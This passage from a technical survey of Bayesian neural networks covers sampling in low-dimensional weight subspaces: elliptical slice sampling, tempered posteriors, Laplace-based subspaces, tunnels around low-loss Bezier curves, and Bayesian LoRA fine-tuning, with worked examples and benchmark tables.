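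1. Draw a second point $\nu$ from the prior. The two points define an ellipse around the origin, $z(\theta) = z\cos\theta + \nu\sin\theta$, with the current point at $\theta = 0$.
2. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set the threshold $\log y = \log p(D \mid z) + \log u$.
3. Draw an angle $\theta$ uniformly from the full circle and set the bracket of allowed angles to $[\theta - 2\pi,\ \theta]$.
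4. If $\log p(D \mid z(\theta)) > \log y$, move to $z(\theta)$ and stop.
5. Otherwise, shrink the bracket by moving its lower end to $\theta$ if $\theta$ is negative, or its upper end if $\theta$ is positive. Draw a new angle from the bracket and return to step 4.

For example, let $z = (2, 0)$ and $\nu = (0, 1)$. A first angle of 200° gives the point $(-1.88, -0.34)$ and the bracket from −160° to 200°. If the likelihood there is too low, the next angle is drawn from the same bracket, because 200° is already its upper end. If the second angle is −90°, which gives $(0, -1)$, and this point also fails, the bracket shrinks to −90° to 200°. A third angle of 40° gives $(1.53, 0.64)$, and the sampler moves there if the likelihood is above the threshold. The bracket always contains the current point, which passes the test, so there is always an acceptable point left to find.

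If $z$ and $\nu$ are independent draws from the same Gaussian, moving along the ellipse rotates the pair to $z\cos\theta + \nu\sin\theta$ and $\nu\cos\theta - z\sin\theta$, which leaves their joint prior density unchanged. The acceptance test therefore needs only the likelihood. Murray and colleagues proved that the posterior is the chain's stationary distribution. In *Geometric Convergence of Elliptical Slice Sampling*, Natarovskii, Rudolf and Sprungk (2021) showed that the chain converges at a geometric rate under weak conditions on the posterior.

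The method needs neither gradients nor tuning, which *Multiproposal Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026) lists as its main advantages. But each try requires a forward pass through the full training set. If a sample takes three tries on average, 100 samples require 300 passes, about as much computation as 100 epochs of training. With a random slice, sampling accounts for nearly all the computation.

### Following a curved posterior

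Izmailov and colleagues compared elliptical slice sampling with two kinds of variational inference, which searches a chosen family of distributions for the one that best fits the posterior. One family was Gaussians with independent coordinates. The other was RealNVP, which uses an invertible neural network to bend a Gaussian into more complicated shapes. They tested the methods on a regression problem with one input variable, small enough to plot. In the random and principal-component slices, the posterior was close to Gaussian and every method gave reasonable samples. In the curve plane, both variational methods failed to fit the posterior.

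The Gaussian fails because the ridge is curved. Points spread evenly along the parabola average to $(0,\ 2b/3)$, which is inside the bend, $b/3$ from the top of the ridge. A Gaussian can either cover a short, nearly straight stretch of the ridge or spread over the high-loss area inside the bend. RealNVP could represent the bend in principle, but Izmailov and colleagues suspect that it lacks a built-in tendency towards such shapes and that the usual variational training objective makes them hard to learn.

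Elliptical slice sampling only compares likelihoods at individual points, so it doesn't need a description of the ridge. Its ellipse can cross the ridge in several places, so a single step can jump from one arm of the parabola to the other without following the bend. This works well in two dimensions, where a random ellipse has a fair chance of crossing the ridge again.

The choice of slice also made a clear difference to predictions in the regression problem, where a network with four hidden layers was fitted to 400 points in three separate input intervals. Away from the data, uncertainty hardly grew in a ten-dimensional random slice but grew clearly in a ten-dimensional principal-component slice. The two-dimensional curve plane gave the most adaptable uncertainty, narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. Variational inference over all the weights fitted the data poorly. A Gaussian process,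 which places a prior directly on functions, became uncertain much faster outside the data, arguably too fast. These comparisons were judged from plots, without an exact posterior for the network, but they show that two well-chosen directions can give more varied predictions than ten random ones.

### Results on image classification

The next test used a PreResNet-164, a variant of ResNet-164, on CIFAR-100. Izmailov and colleagues report means and standard deviations over three runs:

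| Slice | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.686 ± 0.005 | 80.2 ± 0.03% |
| Principal components | 0.665 ± 0.004 | 80.5 ± 0.1% |
| Plane containing a curve | 0.649 ± 0.01 | 81.6 ± 0.3% |

The order matches the regression plots. The remaining image experiments use principal components because constructing the curve plane takes about three training runs.

The difference between the top two rows is uncertain. An appendix gives the NLL of elliptical slice sampling in the principal-component slice as 0.6858 ± 0.0052, the same figure the main table gives for random directions, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The paper is also inconsistent about whether these slices had five or ten dimensions.

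The curve plane's advantage is clearer, especially in accuracy, but it may come from either the curve or the inclusion of a second solution. The plane's samples can come from around two independently trained solutions, whereas the other slices surround only one. The comparison does not include an ensemble of the two endpoints, which would help to separate these effects. The curve plane's NLL is close to that of the five-network ensemble tested by Maddox and colleagues, but the two sets of results are only roughly comparable because SWAG scored 0.660 in their experiments and 0.708 here.

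For principal-component slices, a comparison with temperature scaling is revealing. The next table gives the NLL on CIFAR-100 for three networks.

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SWA network | 1.278 | 0.737 | 0.668 |
| The same network with temperature scaling | 1.039 | 0.677 | 0.613 |
| Slice, Gaussian variational inference | 0.990 | 0.664 | 0.605 |
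| Slice, elliptical slice sampling | 1.015 | 0.686 | 0.610 |
| SWAG | 0.948 | 0.708 | 0.608 |

Temperature scaling alone achieves 82% to 87% of the NLL reduction that the slice achieves with variational inference, and it needs only one network per prediction. The slice also raises accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, which temperature scaling cannot do. Elliptical slice sampling has no advantage over the Gaussian here, as expected where the posterior is nearly Gaussian.

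On regression datasets, the slices gave better prediction intervals. For concrete strength, 95% intervals from ordinarily trained networks contained 86% of the test values, while those from the principal-component slice contained 94%.

### Tempering

None of the image results come from the actual posterior in the slice. Izmailov and colleagues used the tempered posterior

$$p_T(z \mid D) \propto p(D \mid z)^{1/T}\, p(z),$$

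with $T = 5{,}000$ for the random and principal-component slices and $T = 10{,}000$ for the curve plane. They chose these values by cross-validation with a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. The log-likelihood is a sum over 50,000 training images, so dividing it by 5,000 gives the whole training set the weight of ten images. At 10,000, it has the weight of five.

With $T$ close to 1, the samples clustered around the best-fitting point, and averaging them gave no improvement over ordinary training. Values of $T$ between about 1,000 and 10,000 gave good results, and the choice affected NLL more than accuracy. As $T$ increases further, the posterior approaches the prior and the predictions become less confident. Sampling also gets easier. *Adaptive Generalized Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026) shows that successive samples are uncorrelated if the posterior equals an isotropic Gaussian prior.

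Tempering also determines whether a sampler can follow a low-loss curve. Ignoring the prior, the table converts differences in loss, including the barriers between two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100, into ratios of posterior density.

| Rise in training loss per image | $T = 1$ | $T = 5{,}000$ | $T = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| 0.02 (Bezier curve) | $e^{-1000}$ | 0.82 | 0.90 |
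| 5.45 (straight line) | $e^{-272{,}500}$ | $2 \times 10^{-24}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$ |

At $T = 1$, even the low barrier on the curve makes the curve's highest-loss point practically unreachable. At $T = 10{,}000$, the density at that point is 90% of the density at the curve's ends, while the barrier on the straight line between the ends is still too high to cross. The posterior in the curve plane is a continuous ridge largely because of the tempering.

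Izmailov and colleagues justify tempering by counting parameters. The full network has far more weights than there are training examples, but the slice has far fewer coordinates, so the data pin them down too tightly. A calculation for regression supports this. Suppose the measurements have noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and approximate the network by a linear function of its weights near $\hat w$. Averaged over the training inputs, the variance of the prediction caused by uncertainty in $z$ is then at most

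$$\frac{K\,T}{N}\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The bound is the same for any $K$ directions. With $K = 5$, $N = 50{,}000$ and $T = 1$, it is 0.0001 times the noise variance, so the sampled networks are practically identical on the training data. With $T = 5{,}000$, it is half the noise variance. For the full network, the data can determine up to $N$ directions instead of $K$, so the corresponding bound without tempering is the noise variance itself. Tempering thus widens the few directions in the slice to make up for the many that the slice leaves out.

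### What remains of the Bayesian reading

Restricting the weights to a slice changes the model, unlike a reparameterisation, which describes the same distribution in different coordinates and can be reversed. Nearly every weight setting lies outside the slice and so has no coordinates $z$. The slice, like ESPRO's triangles, also has zero probability under the full posterior, so Izmailov and colleagues treat it as a new model that shares many functions with the original network. Perfect sampling within the slice gives an exact answer for the new model, which may be inaccurate for the original.

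The new model also uses the training data twice, once to set the prior and again in the likelihood. The prior is centred on a solution found by training, and for two of the three slices, training also determines the directions. This double counting makes the posterior too confident. Tempering may compensate for this as well, but no calculation shows that a factor of 5,000 is the right amount.

When $T$ is chosen by cross-validation, the tempered posterior is best understood as a tuned way of choosing networks to average. It resembles temperature scaling in being tuned, but it can also change which label the average favours because it changes which networks are averaged.

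Generalised Bayesian inference offers a more principled defence, because it allows an update based on any loss function in place of the likelihood. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, use the average loss per example instead of the sum, which is the same as setting $T = N$. They fit a Gaussian around a trained network in the directions where the loss curves most. For a classifier, the variance in a direction with curvature $\lambda_j$ is

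$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{N\lambda_j/T + 1/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance. With $T = 1$, this shrinks as the dataset grows. With $T = N$, the size of the dataset drops out.

In one of their regression problems, Edeling and Coveney added directions until 90% intervals contained at least 90% of held-out data. With $T = N$, two directions were enough for both 50 and 1,000 training points. With $T = 1$, the method needed 31 directions for 50 points and 43 for 1,000, and by then the average prediction had worsened. They built the intervals by running sampled weights through the network, apparently without a separate term for measurement noise. If so, the spread of the sampled weights has to cover the noise too, which favours the wider posterior at $T = N$.

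Setting $T = N$ did badly on a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. Without sampling the weights, the network produced 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. Sampling with $T = N$ reduced this to 6,863 along one direction and 4,435 along three, while $T = 1$ left it almost unchanged.

Setting $T = N$ removes the need for cross-validation, but a thousand measurements then leave as much uncertainty about the weights as fifty if the shape of the average loss stays the same. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that the two settings define different posteriors and that a Bayesian posterior should narrow as data accumulate.

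### Choosing directions to match the full posterior

Another remedy is to keep $T = 1$ and choose better directions. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (Faller and Martin, 2026) does this for the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on a trained solution. The Gaussian's covariance matrix $\Psi$ is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior, so the Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is flat. For large networks, $\Psi$ is too big to compute or store.

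Faller and Martin look at predictions instead of weights. They approximate the network near the solution by a linear function of its weights, and let $J$ be the matrix of gradients of its outputs at a chosen set of inputs. The covariance of these outputs is

$$\Sigma = J\,\Psi\,J^\top$$

for the full approximation, and

$$\Sigma_P = J P\,(P^\top \Psi^{-1} P)^{-1} P^\top J^\top$$

for a slice with directions $P$. They choose $P$ to make the difference between the two matrices as small as possible, measured by the sum of its squared entries. One solution is

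$$P = \Psi J^\top U_s,$$

where the columns of $U_s$ are the $s$ leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. All other solutions span the same slice, provided that the $s$-th eigenvalue is larger than the next. The formula favours directions in which the weights are uncertain and the outputs also respond strongly.

Suppose a network has two weights with posterior variances 4 and 1, and its output at one input has gradient $(1, 3)$. The full variance of the output is $1^2 \cdot 4 + 3^2 \cdot 1 = 13$. A slice along the more uncertain weight captures a variance of 4, and a slice along the other captures 9. The formula gives the direction $(4, 3)$, which captures all 13. One direction is enough here because there is only one output to match. Matching the outputs at more inputs generally requires more directions. Faller and Martin also proved that a slice can understate the variance of the full approximation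 but never overstate it.

The ideal slice requires the full matrix $\Psi$ and the inputs on which the network will later make predictions. The practical version uses an estimate of $\Psi$ that takes less computation and a sample of training inputs. Faller and Martin measure how close a slice comes to the full approximation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictive distributions, which is zero when they are identical. For networks too large for this, they compare slices by the trace of $\Sigma_P$, the total variance of the outputs. Since the variance within a slice cannot exceed that of the full approximation, a larger trace means that the slice captures more of it. In small networks, the two measures ranked the slices almost identically.

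The ideal slice came close to the full approximation even though its dimension was a small fraction of the number of weights, often below 1%. The practical slices usually came closer than methods that select individual weights. The results below are for the best practical version, which estimates $\Psi$ layer by layer. ImageNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Directions | NLL, trained network | NLL, slice | ECE, trained network | ECE, slice |
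|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 120 | 0.293 | 0.248 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 120 | 0.289 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet10 | 50 | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| ImageNet10 | 100 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

These gains did not require tempering, so a low-dimensional slice does not have to produce overconfident predictions. But the slices are much larger than those of Izmailov and colleagues, and the improvement disappeared on ImageNet10 at 100 directions. More variance is better only up to a point, and matching the full Laplace approximation helps only if that approximation is good. The Laplace approximation describes one solution and its immediate surroundings, so it cannot represent a curved ridge or a second solution.

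The results also help explain why Edeling and Coveney found $T = 1$ so overconfident. Their method keeps the directions of highest curvature, which the data determine most precisely. The principal components of SGD's path have a similar problem, since Izmailov and colleagues cite evidence that these components correspond to directions of high curvature. Faller and Martin's formula, by contrast, gives extra weight to uncertain directions.

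### Larger networks

Storing the directions becomes a problem as networks grow. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, 100 directions take 1.1 billion numbers. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (Flynn, Jantre and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memory needed to find good directions by randomly assigning the weights to groups that move together. It then looked for the combinations of groups that affect the output most. This worked for networks with up to 500 million weights, more than ten times the limit of the uncompressed method. On five small regression datasets, 16 directions found this way gave an NLL at most 0.05 lower than 16 random ones, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. When the compression was strong, random directions did worse than the ones found this way.

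*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) combines the idea with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices. The method inserts a short list of random scaling factors between the two thin matrices and learns the factors' distribution by variational inference. This adds only about 1,000 parameters when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the method also ran on a 32-billion-parameter model. Its uncertainty estimates matched or beat those of earlier Bayesian versions of LoRA. The thin matrices define the slice and are learned along with the distribution, so the slice changes during training, unlike those of Izmailov and colleagues. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) instead places a small matrix between two projections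 and fits a Gaussian to its entries with SWAG or the Laplace approximation.

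## Sampling in a tunnel around a curve

Izmailov and colleagues got their best image results from a plane containing a low-loss curve, but only a bent strip of such a plane has low loss. A sampler that explores the whole plane wastes many of its tries, and the waste grows quickly with the dimension of the slice. For example, a straight tube that runs across a ball and has a tenth of its radius covers about 13% of the ball in two dimensions, but only about $4 \times 10^{-19}$ of it in 20 dimensions. Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025), in *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, keep the sampler near the curve by changing the coordinates. One coordinate measures the position along the curve, and the others measure displacements at right angles to it, so together they describe a tunnel around the curve.

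### A curve with free control points

The older method trains two solutions and then the curve between them, and the result spans only two dimensions. Dold, Rügamer and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Semi-structured Subspace Inference*, instead trained the whole curve in a single run, with as many control points as they wanted. A Bezier curve with $K+1$ control points $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_K$ is

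$$b(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \omega_k(t)\,\theta_k, \qquad \omega_k(t) = \binom{K}{k}(1-t)^{K-k}\,t^k.$$

Training follows the same steps as for the connecting curves of Garipov and colleagues, except that all the control points start at random and move during training. At the randomly drawn $t$, each $\theta_k$ moves by the usual gradient step multiplied by $\omega_k(t)$. The finished curve lies in a $K$-dimensional slice, so each extra control point adds a dimension. It also takes more memory, because the computer has to store $K+1$ complete sets of weights.

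The 2024 paper applied this to semi-structured models, which add a simple formula to a neural network:

$$\mu = x^\top \beta + f_w(u).$$

In a model of skin cancer, $x$ could be the patient's age, $u$ a photograph of the lesion, and $\beta$ the effect of age. A doctor may want to know how certain the effect of age is, but nobody interprets a single network weight. The method therefore confines only the network weights $w$ to the slice and samples $\beta$ without this restriction. When Dold and colleagues confined both to one slice, the samples did not accurately represent the posterior of $\beta$.

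On a small test problem with 337 network weights, a two-dimensional slice gave uncertainty bands that were too narrow. With 12 dimensions, the bands nearly matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over all the parameters, and the LPPD was 1.27, versus 1.26 for the full sampler. In simulations with 50 datasets per setting, the posterior mean of $\beta$ was right for every slice dimension, but its posterior standard deviation was too small when the slice had few dimensions.

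Results on real data were more mixed. On a diabetes dataset, a five-dimensional slice had an LPPD of −1.21, close to the −1.18 of full-space sampling. On the airfoil dataset, where the task is to predict the noise made by a wing section, the slice had an LPPD of −0.19, while full-space sampling had 0.92. On 33,058 skin-lesion records, a two-dimensional slice had an LPPD of −0.072, compared with −0.076 for a Laplace approximation. The slice also ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the Laplace approximation.

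The 2024 method does not use tempering. Tempering would also widen the posterior of $\beta$, even though the slice does not restrict $\beta$. The tunnel method has no separate part like $\beta$ and uses tempering again.

### Why the curve does not shrink to a point

The training objective doesn't keep the control points apart. If they all moved to the best single network, the curve would have zero length and the lowest possible average loss. Dold and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that training noise prevents this, because the points can be scattered in far more ways than they can coincide.

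They illustrate the argument with a model in which the loss is perfectly flat, so that each step is pure noise:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta\,\omega_k(t)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I_D),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $D$ the number of weights. The control points behave like the beads of a polymer chain in a warm liquid. For a quadratic curve, one step changes the difference between the two ends by $\eta\,(2t-1)\,\epsilon$, because $t^2 - (1-t)^2 = 2t - 1$. The average of $(2t-1)^2$ over all $t$ is one third. If the ends start together, after $n$ steps

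$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_2 - \theta_0\rVert^2 = \tfrac13\, n\,\eta^2\sigma^2 D.$$

The distance therefore grows as the square root of training time, and doubling it takes four times as many steps.

Small networks behaved similarly. The training loss levelled off after about 500 epochs, and from about 2,000 epochs the length of the curve grew as the square root of the number of epochs. Training became unstable at around 100,000 epochs. However, the model predicts that the total length of the chain does not depend on the number of control points, whereas the measured length was proportional to it. Dold and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

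In practice, training stops when the loss on held-out data stops improving, typically after 100 to 10,000 epochs. The length of the curve depends partly on this stopping point, so it is a poor measure of how far the posterior extends.

Weight decay works against the diffusion by pulling every control point towards zero. In the flat model, each step also shrinks the distance between the ends by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The distance levels off after roughly $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps, or about 1,000 steps for $\eta = 0.005$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. In the experiments, a weight decay of 0.1 stopped the growth and in extreme cases made the curve collapse. Wortsman and colleagues had a similar problem with their lines and added a penalty to keep the endpoints apart. The collapse is awkward for a Bayesian method because weight decay corresponds to the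 usual Gaussian prior on the weights.

Assuming a flat loss also ignores changes in curvature. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, consider a valley whose loss is $\tfrac12 g(y)x^2$, where $y$ runs along the floor and $g(y)$ measures how steep the sides are. The floor is level, but noise keeps pushing the weights up the sides, and the same displacement raises the loss more where the valley is narrower. On average this produces a force of $-T g'(y)/g(y)$ towards the wider parts, where $T$ is the strength of the noise.

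They found the same effect in Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Curvature rose along low-loss paths between solutions, and networks placed on such a path drifted back to its ends, even when the loss was slightly higher there. The drift was faster with larger learning rates and smaller batches. A curve with free ends might likewise slide into one wide area instead of spreading out evenly.

A long curve could also consist of networks that all compute the same function. To check for this, Dold and colleagues plotted predictions along a curve trained on synthetic data. The functions changed smoothly with $t$, and they varied more with 21 control points than with three.

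They also proved that a narrow tunnel contains no permuted copies of the same network if the biases in every control point are in ascending order. Each network on the curve is a weighted average of the control points, so its biases are also in ascending order. Swapping two neurons breaks this order, so the swapped network lies outside the tunnel. Enforcing the order slightly worsened the results on held-out data, which suggests that permuted copies had not been a problem. The proof does not cover copies made by rescaling or splitting neurons.

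### Directions at right angles

At each point of the curve, the derivative $b'(t)$ gives the direction of travel. The tunnel needs $K-1$ more directions $n_1(t), \dots, n_{K-1}(t)$ that are perpendicular to it and to one another and that stay inside the slice. A network in the tunnel then has the weights

$$w = b(t) + \xi_1 n_1(t) + \dots + \xi_{K-1} n_{K-1}(t),$$

and the sampler works with $t$ and $\xi = (\xi_1, \dots, \xi_{K-1})$.

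The textbook choice of perpendicular directions, the Frenet–Serret frame, comes from the higher derivatives of the curve. It is undefined wherever one of these derivatives is zero, and its directions can flip where the curve starts to bend the other way. A sampler that crossed such a flip would jump to the opposite side of the tunnel. Dold and colleagues instead use a rotation-minimising frame, which turns only as much as needed to stay perpendicular to the curve. They carry the directions forward from an earlier point, subtract any part that lies along the curve's new direction, and rescale them to length one.

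A quadratic curve in the plane shows how this works. With control points $(-2, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 0)$, the curve is

$$b(t) = (4t - 2,\; 8t(1-t)),$$

an arch with its top at $(0, 2)$. There is only one perpendicular direction, which here points to the inside of the arch.

| $t$ | Point on the curve | Speed $\lVert b'(t)\rVert$ | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 0) | 8.94 | (0.89, −0.45) |
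| 0.25 | (−1, 1.5) | 5.66 | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 0.5 | (0, 2) | 4.00 | (0, −1) |
| 0.75 | (1, 1.5) | 5.66 | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 8.94 | (−0.89, −0.45) |

To get from the first row to the second, we take the stored direction $(0.89, -0.45)$ and subtract its component along the new direction of travel, $(0.71, 0.71)$. This leaves $(0.67, -0.67)$, which we rescale to length one to get $(0.71, -0.71)$.

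The same calculation goes wrong if the curve has turned too far since the direction was stored. The arch turns by 127° in total, and applying the subtraction directly from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives $(0.89, 0.45)$, which points to the outside. The method avoids this by storing a new frame whenever the curve has turned by more than 45° since the last one. For the arch, it would store frames at about $t = 0$, $0.42$ and $0.63$.

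### A prior that follows the curve

In the simplest prior for the tunnel, $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and each $\xi_j$ is Gaussian with mean zero, so the density is highest on the curve and decreases away from it. But equal steps in $t$ do not cover equal distances along the curve. On the arch, the middle half of the $t$ values covers only 39% of the length, so the prior puts too much density near the top and too little near the ends.

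Bending distorts the prior as well. A small rectangle in the coordinates $(t, \xi)$ covers an area in the plane that is larger by the factor

$$\lVert b'(t)\rVert\,\big(1 - \kappa(t)\,\xi\big),$$

where $\kappa(t)$ is the curvature and $\xi$ is positive towards the inside of the bend. At the top of the arch, the curvature is 1 and the speed is 4. Half a unit inside the arch, the factor is 2, and half a unit outside it is 6. The same prior probability is therefore packed three times as densely on the inside.

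This factor generalizes to the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to the tunnel coordinates. Including the determinant in the prior would correct both distortions. Dold and colleagues derive the full correction but apply only the part that accounts for speed along the curve, because the determinant takes more computation as $K$ grows. The partial correction is equivalent to drawing the position uniformly by distance along the curve. On the arch, it lowers the prior density of $t$ at the top to 0.68 and raises it at the ends to 1.51, but the threefold difference between the inside and the outside of the bend remains.

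Far from the curve, a point can also have more than one set of coordinates. The point $(0, 0.5)$ lies 1.5 units directly below the top of the arch, but it is also 1.41 units from the curve along the perpendiculars at $t = 0.25$ and $t = 0.75$. The Gaussian should therefore be narrow compared with the radius of the tightest bend.

### Mixing and temperature

Every network in a tunnel is also in the flat slice, but using the tunnel changes the prior and the route a sampler can take. In the slice, a sampler has to keep changing direction to follow the bent ridge, while in tunnel coordinates the ridge is roughly straight and the sampler can follow it by changing $t$ alone.

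Dold and colleagues tested this on synthetic regression data, with 70 training points and a gap in the middle of the input range. Both methods used the same trained curve, so only the coordinates and the prior differed. They judged the samples by two standard measures:

- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated samples from a chain.
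- $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when all the chains have settled on the same distribution.

The tunnel did better on both. In the flat slice, the effective sample size fell clearly as the dimension rose. Despite the tunnel's better mixing, the two methods predicted about equally well on this problem. Increasing $K$ helped more, especially for LPPD.

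Larger tunnels also worked best at lower temperatures. This agrees with the previous section's bound of $KT/N$ on the relative variance of predictions, since a larger $K$ gives the same bound at a lower $T$. At high temperatures, where the prior dominates, the tunnel beat the flat slice because its prior stays near good networks.

### Regression benchmarks and MNIST

The next comparison used five standard regression datasets and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. For the airfoil data, the network has 657 weights, few enough to sample all of them. The table gives the LPPD with its standard deviation over five splits of the data.

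| Dataset | Older curve plane | Tunnel, 2 dimensions | Tunnel, 20 dimensions | Full weight space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Bike sharing | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.28 ± 0.04 |
| Concrete | −0.29 ± 0.14 | −0.08 ± 0.05 | −0.04 ± 0.09 | 0.09 ± 0.18 |
| Energy | 1.59 ± 0.05 | 1.74 ± 0.14 | 1.70 ± 0.28 | 2.18 ± 0.07 |
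| Yacht | 1.33 ± 0.80 | 0.75 ± 3.01 | 1.33 ± 1.75 | 2.90 ± 0.19 |

On the first four datasets, the 20-dimensional tunnel closes between 19% and 66% of the gap between the curve plane and full-space sampling. On the yacht data, which has only 308 examples, it ties with the curve plane, while the two-dimensional tunnel does worse and its results vary enormously between splits. The full-space reference looks sound, because *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.665 for the airfoil data with another sampler.

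It is less clear that the tunnel coordinates caused the improvement. The two-dimensional tunnel also had a different prior, sampler and curve from the older plane, and the ends of its curve were free to move during training. In the synthetic test, where the curve was the same, the coordinates made little difference to the predictions. Much of the gain may therefore come from training a better curve.

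On the MNIST digits, the LPPD rose as the tunnel grew from two to 20 dimensions, and it was notably better than a Laplace approximation's. Accuracy did not necessarily rise too, and it stayed below the Laplace approximation's. Dold and colleagues explain that the extra dimensions lead away from the path of good networks, so the predictions vary more but the individual networks are worse. Lower temperatures favoured accuracy over LPPD.

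### The deep ensemble baseline

The same benchmark includes deep ensembles of ten networks, and their scores look disastrous, with an LPPD between −1.09 and −0.91 on every dataset. But such similar scores on such different problems are suspicious. If a regression model predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and its root mean squared error is $r$, the average log density is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \ln s - \frac{r^2}{2s^2}.$$

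With $s = 1$, this score cannot exceed −0.92, however accurate the predictions are. The paper scores predictions on standardised data, where a standard deviation of 1 is as large as that of the outcomes themselves. The next table compares the reported scores with the scores the formula gives for $s = 1$ and for the best value, $s = r$.

| Dataset | Ensemble's error $r$ | Reported LPPD | Formula, $s = 1$ | Formula, $s = r$ | Tunnel, 20 dimensions |
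|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.30 | −1.09 | −0.96 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| Bike sharing | 0.26 | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Concrete | 0.31 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Energy | 0.07 | −0.91 | −0.92 | 1.24 | 1.70 |
| Yacht | 0.13 | −0.91 | −0.93 | 0.62 | 1.33 |

Four of the five reported scores are within 0.03 of the value for $s = 1$. The noise level of the ensembles was therefore probably never fitted to the data. With a suitable noise level, the ensembles would still trail the tunnel, but on the energy data the gap would shrink from 2.61 to about 0.46. (The column for $s = r$ is slightly generous, because it sets the noise level from the test errors.)

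Results from other experiments support this reading. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025), deep ensembles have an LPPD of 0.024 and an error of 0.309 on the airfoil data, and an LPPD of 1.227 on the energy data. These numbers are not directly comparable because the networks had only two hidden layers and followed a benchmark in which the noise level can vary with the input. The deep ensembles in the 2024 semi-structured paper show a similar problem. With the three-layer network, they score between −1.99 and −2.20 on all eight datasets, while full-space sampling ranges from −1.43 to 3.31.

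The root mean squared error does not depend on the noise level, so it gives a fairer comparison. On the airfoil data, this error was 0.30 for the ensemble, 0.18 for the 20-dimensional tunnel and 0.15 for full-space sampling. On the bike-sharing data, the three errors were much closer, at 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21.

### Curves for fine-tuning a language model

Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, applied the approach to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained curves only in the space of the small matrices that low-rank adaptation adds. Some curves had free control points, and others joined separately fine-tuned solutions. Straight lines between those solutions crossed loss barriers, but curves made of several Bezier segments avoided them.

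To keep the curve from collapsing, the new method supplements noise with a reward for varied predictions. At each training step, it compares the predictions of two networks half the curve apart and rewards differences between them, up to a limit that protects accuracy. It also drops the perpendicular directions and averages evenly spaced networks along the curve with equal weight, which worked better than weighting them by likelihood. Dold and colleagues suggest that weighting by likelihood would use the training data a second time and remove much of the variety among the networks.

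When training included this reward and added noise to the weights, the sampled networks disagreed more without a loss of performance. But training rewarded disagreement directly, so the increase is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are more accurate.

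## Sampling along low-loss regions in the full weight space

Slices and tunnels leave out nearly every direction in weight space, and they scored worse than sampling all the weights on the regression benchmarks in the previous section. A sampler that can change every weight doesn't need the low-loss region to be mapped beforehand, but it has to find low-loss weights as it runs and can use a lot of computation without moving far through the region.

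### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A sampler that takes random steps has to keep them short enough for the narrow directions of a low-loss region, so it moves slowly along the long ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the weights a momentum, like that of a particle sliding over the loss surface. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used it to sample whole image classifiers. With $f(w) = \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)$, each iteration has three steps:

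1. Draw a momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the motion with many leapfrog steps of size $\Delta$, each consisting of

$$r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, r, \qquad r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w).$$

3. Move to the end point $(w', r')$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(f(w') - f(w) + \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert r'\rVert^2\right)\right\},$$

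and otherwise stay at $w$.

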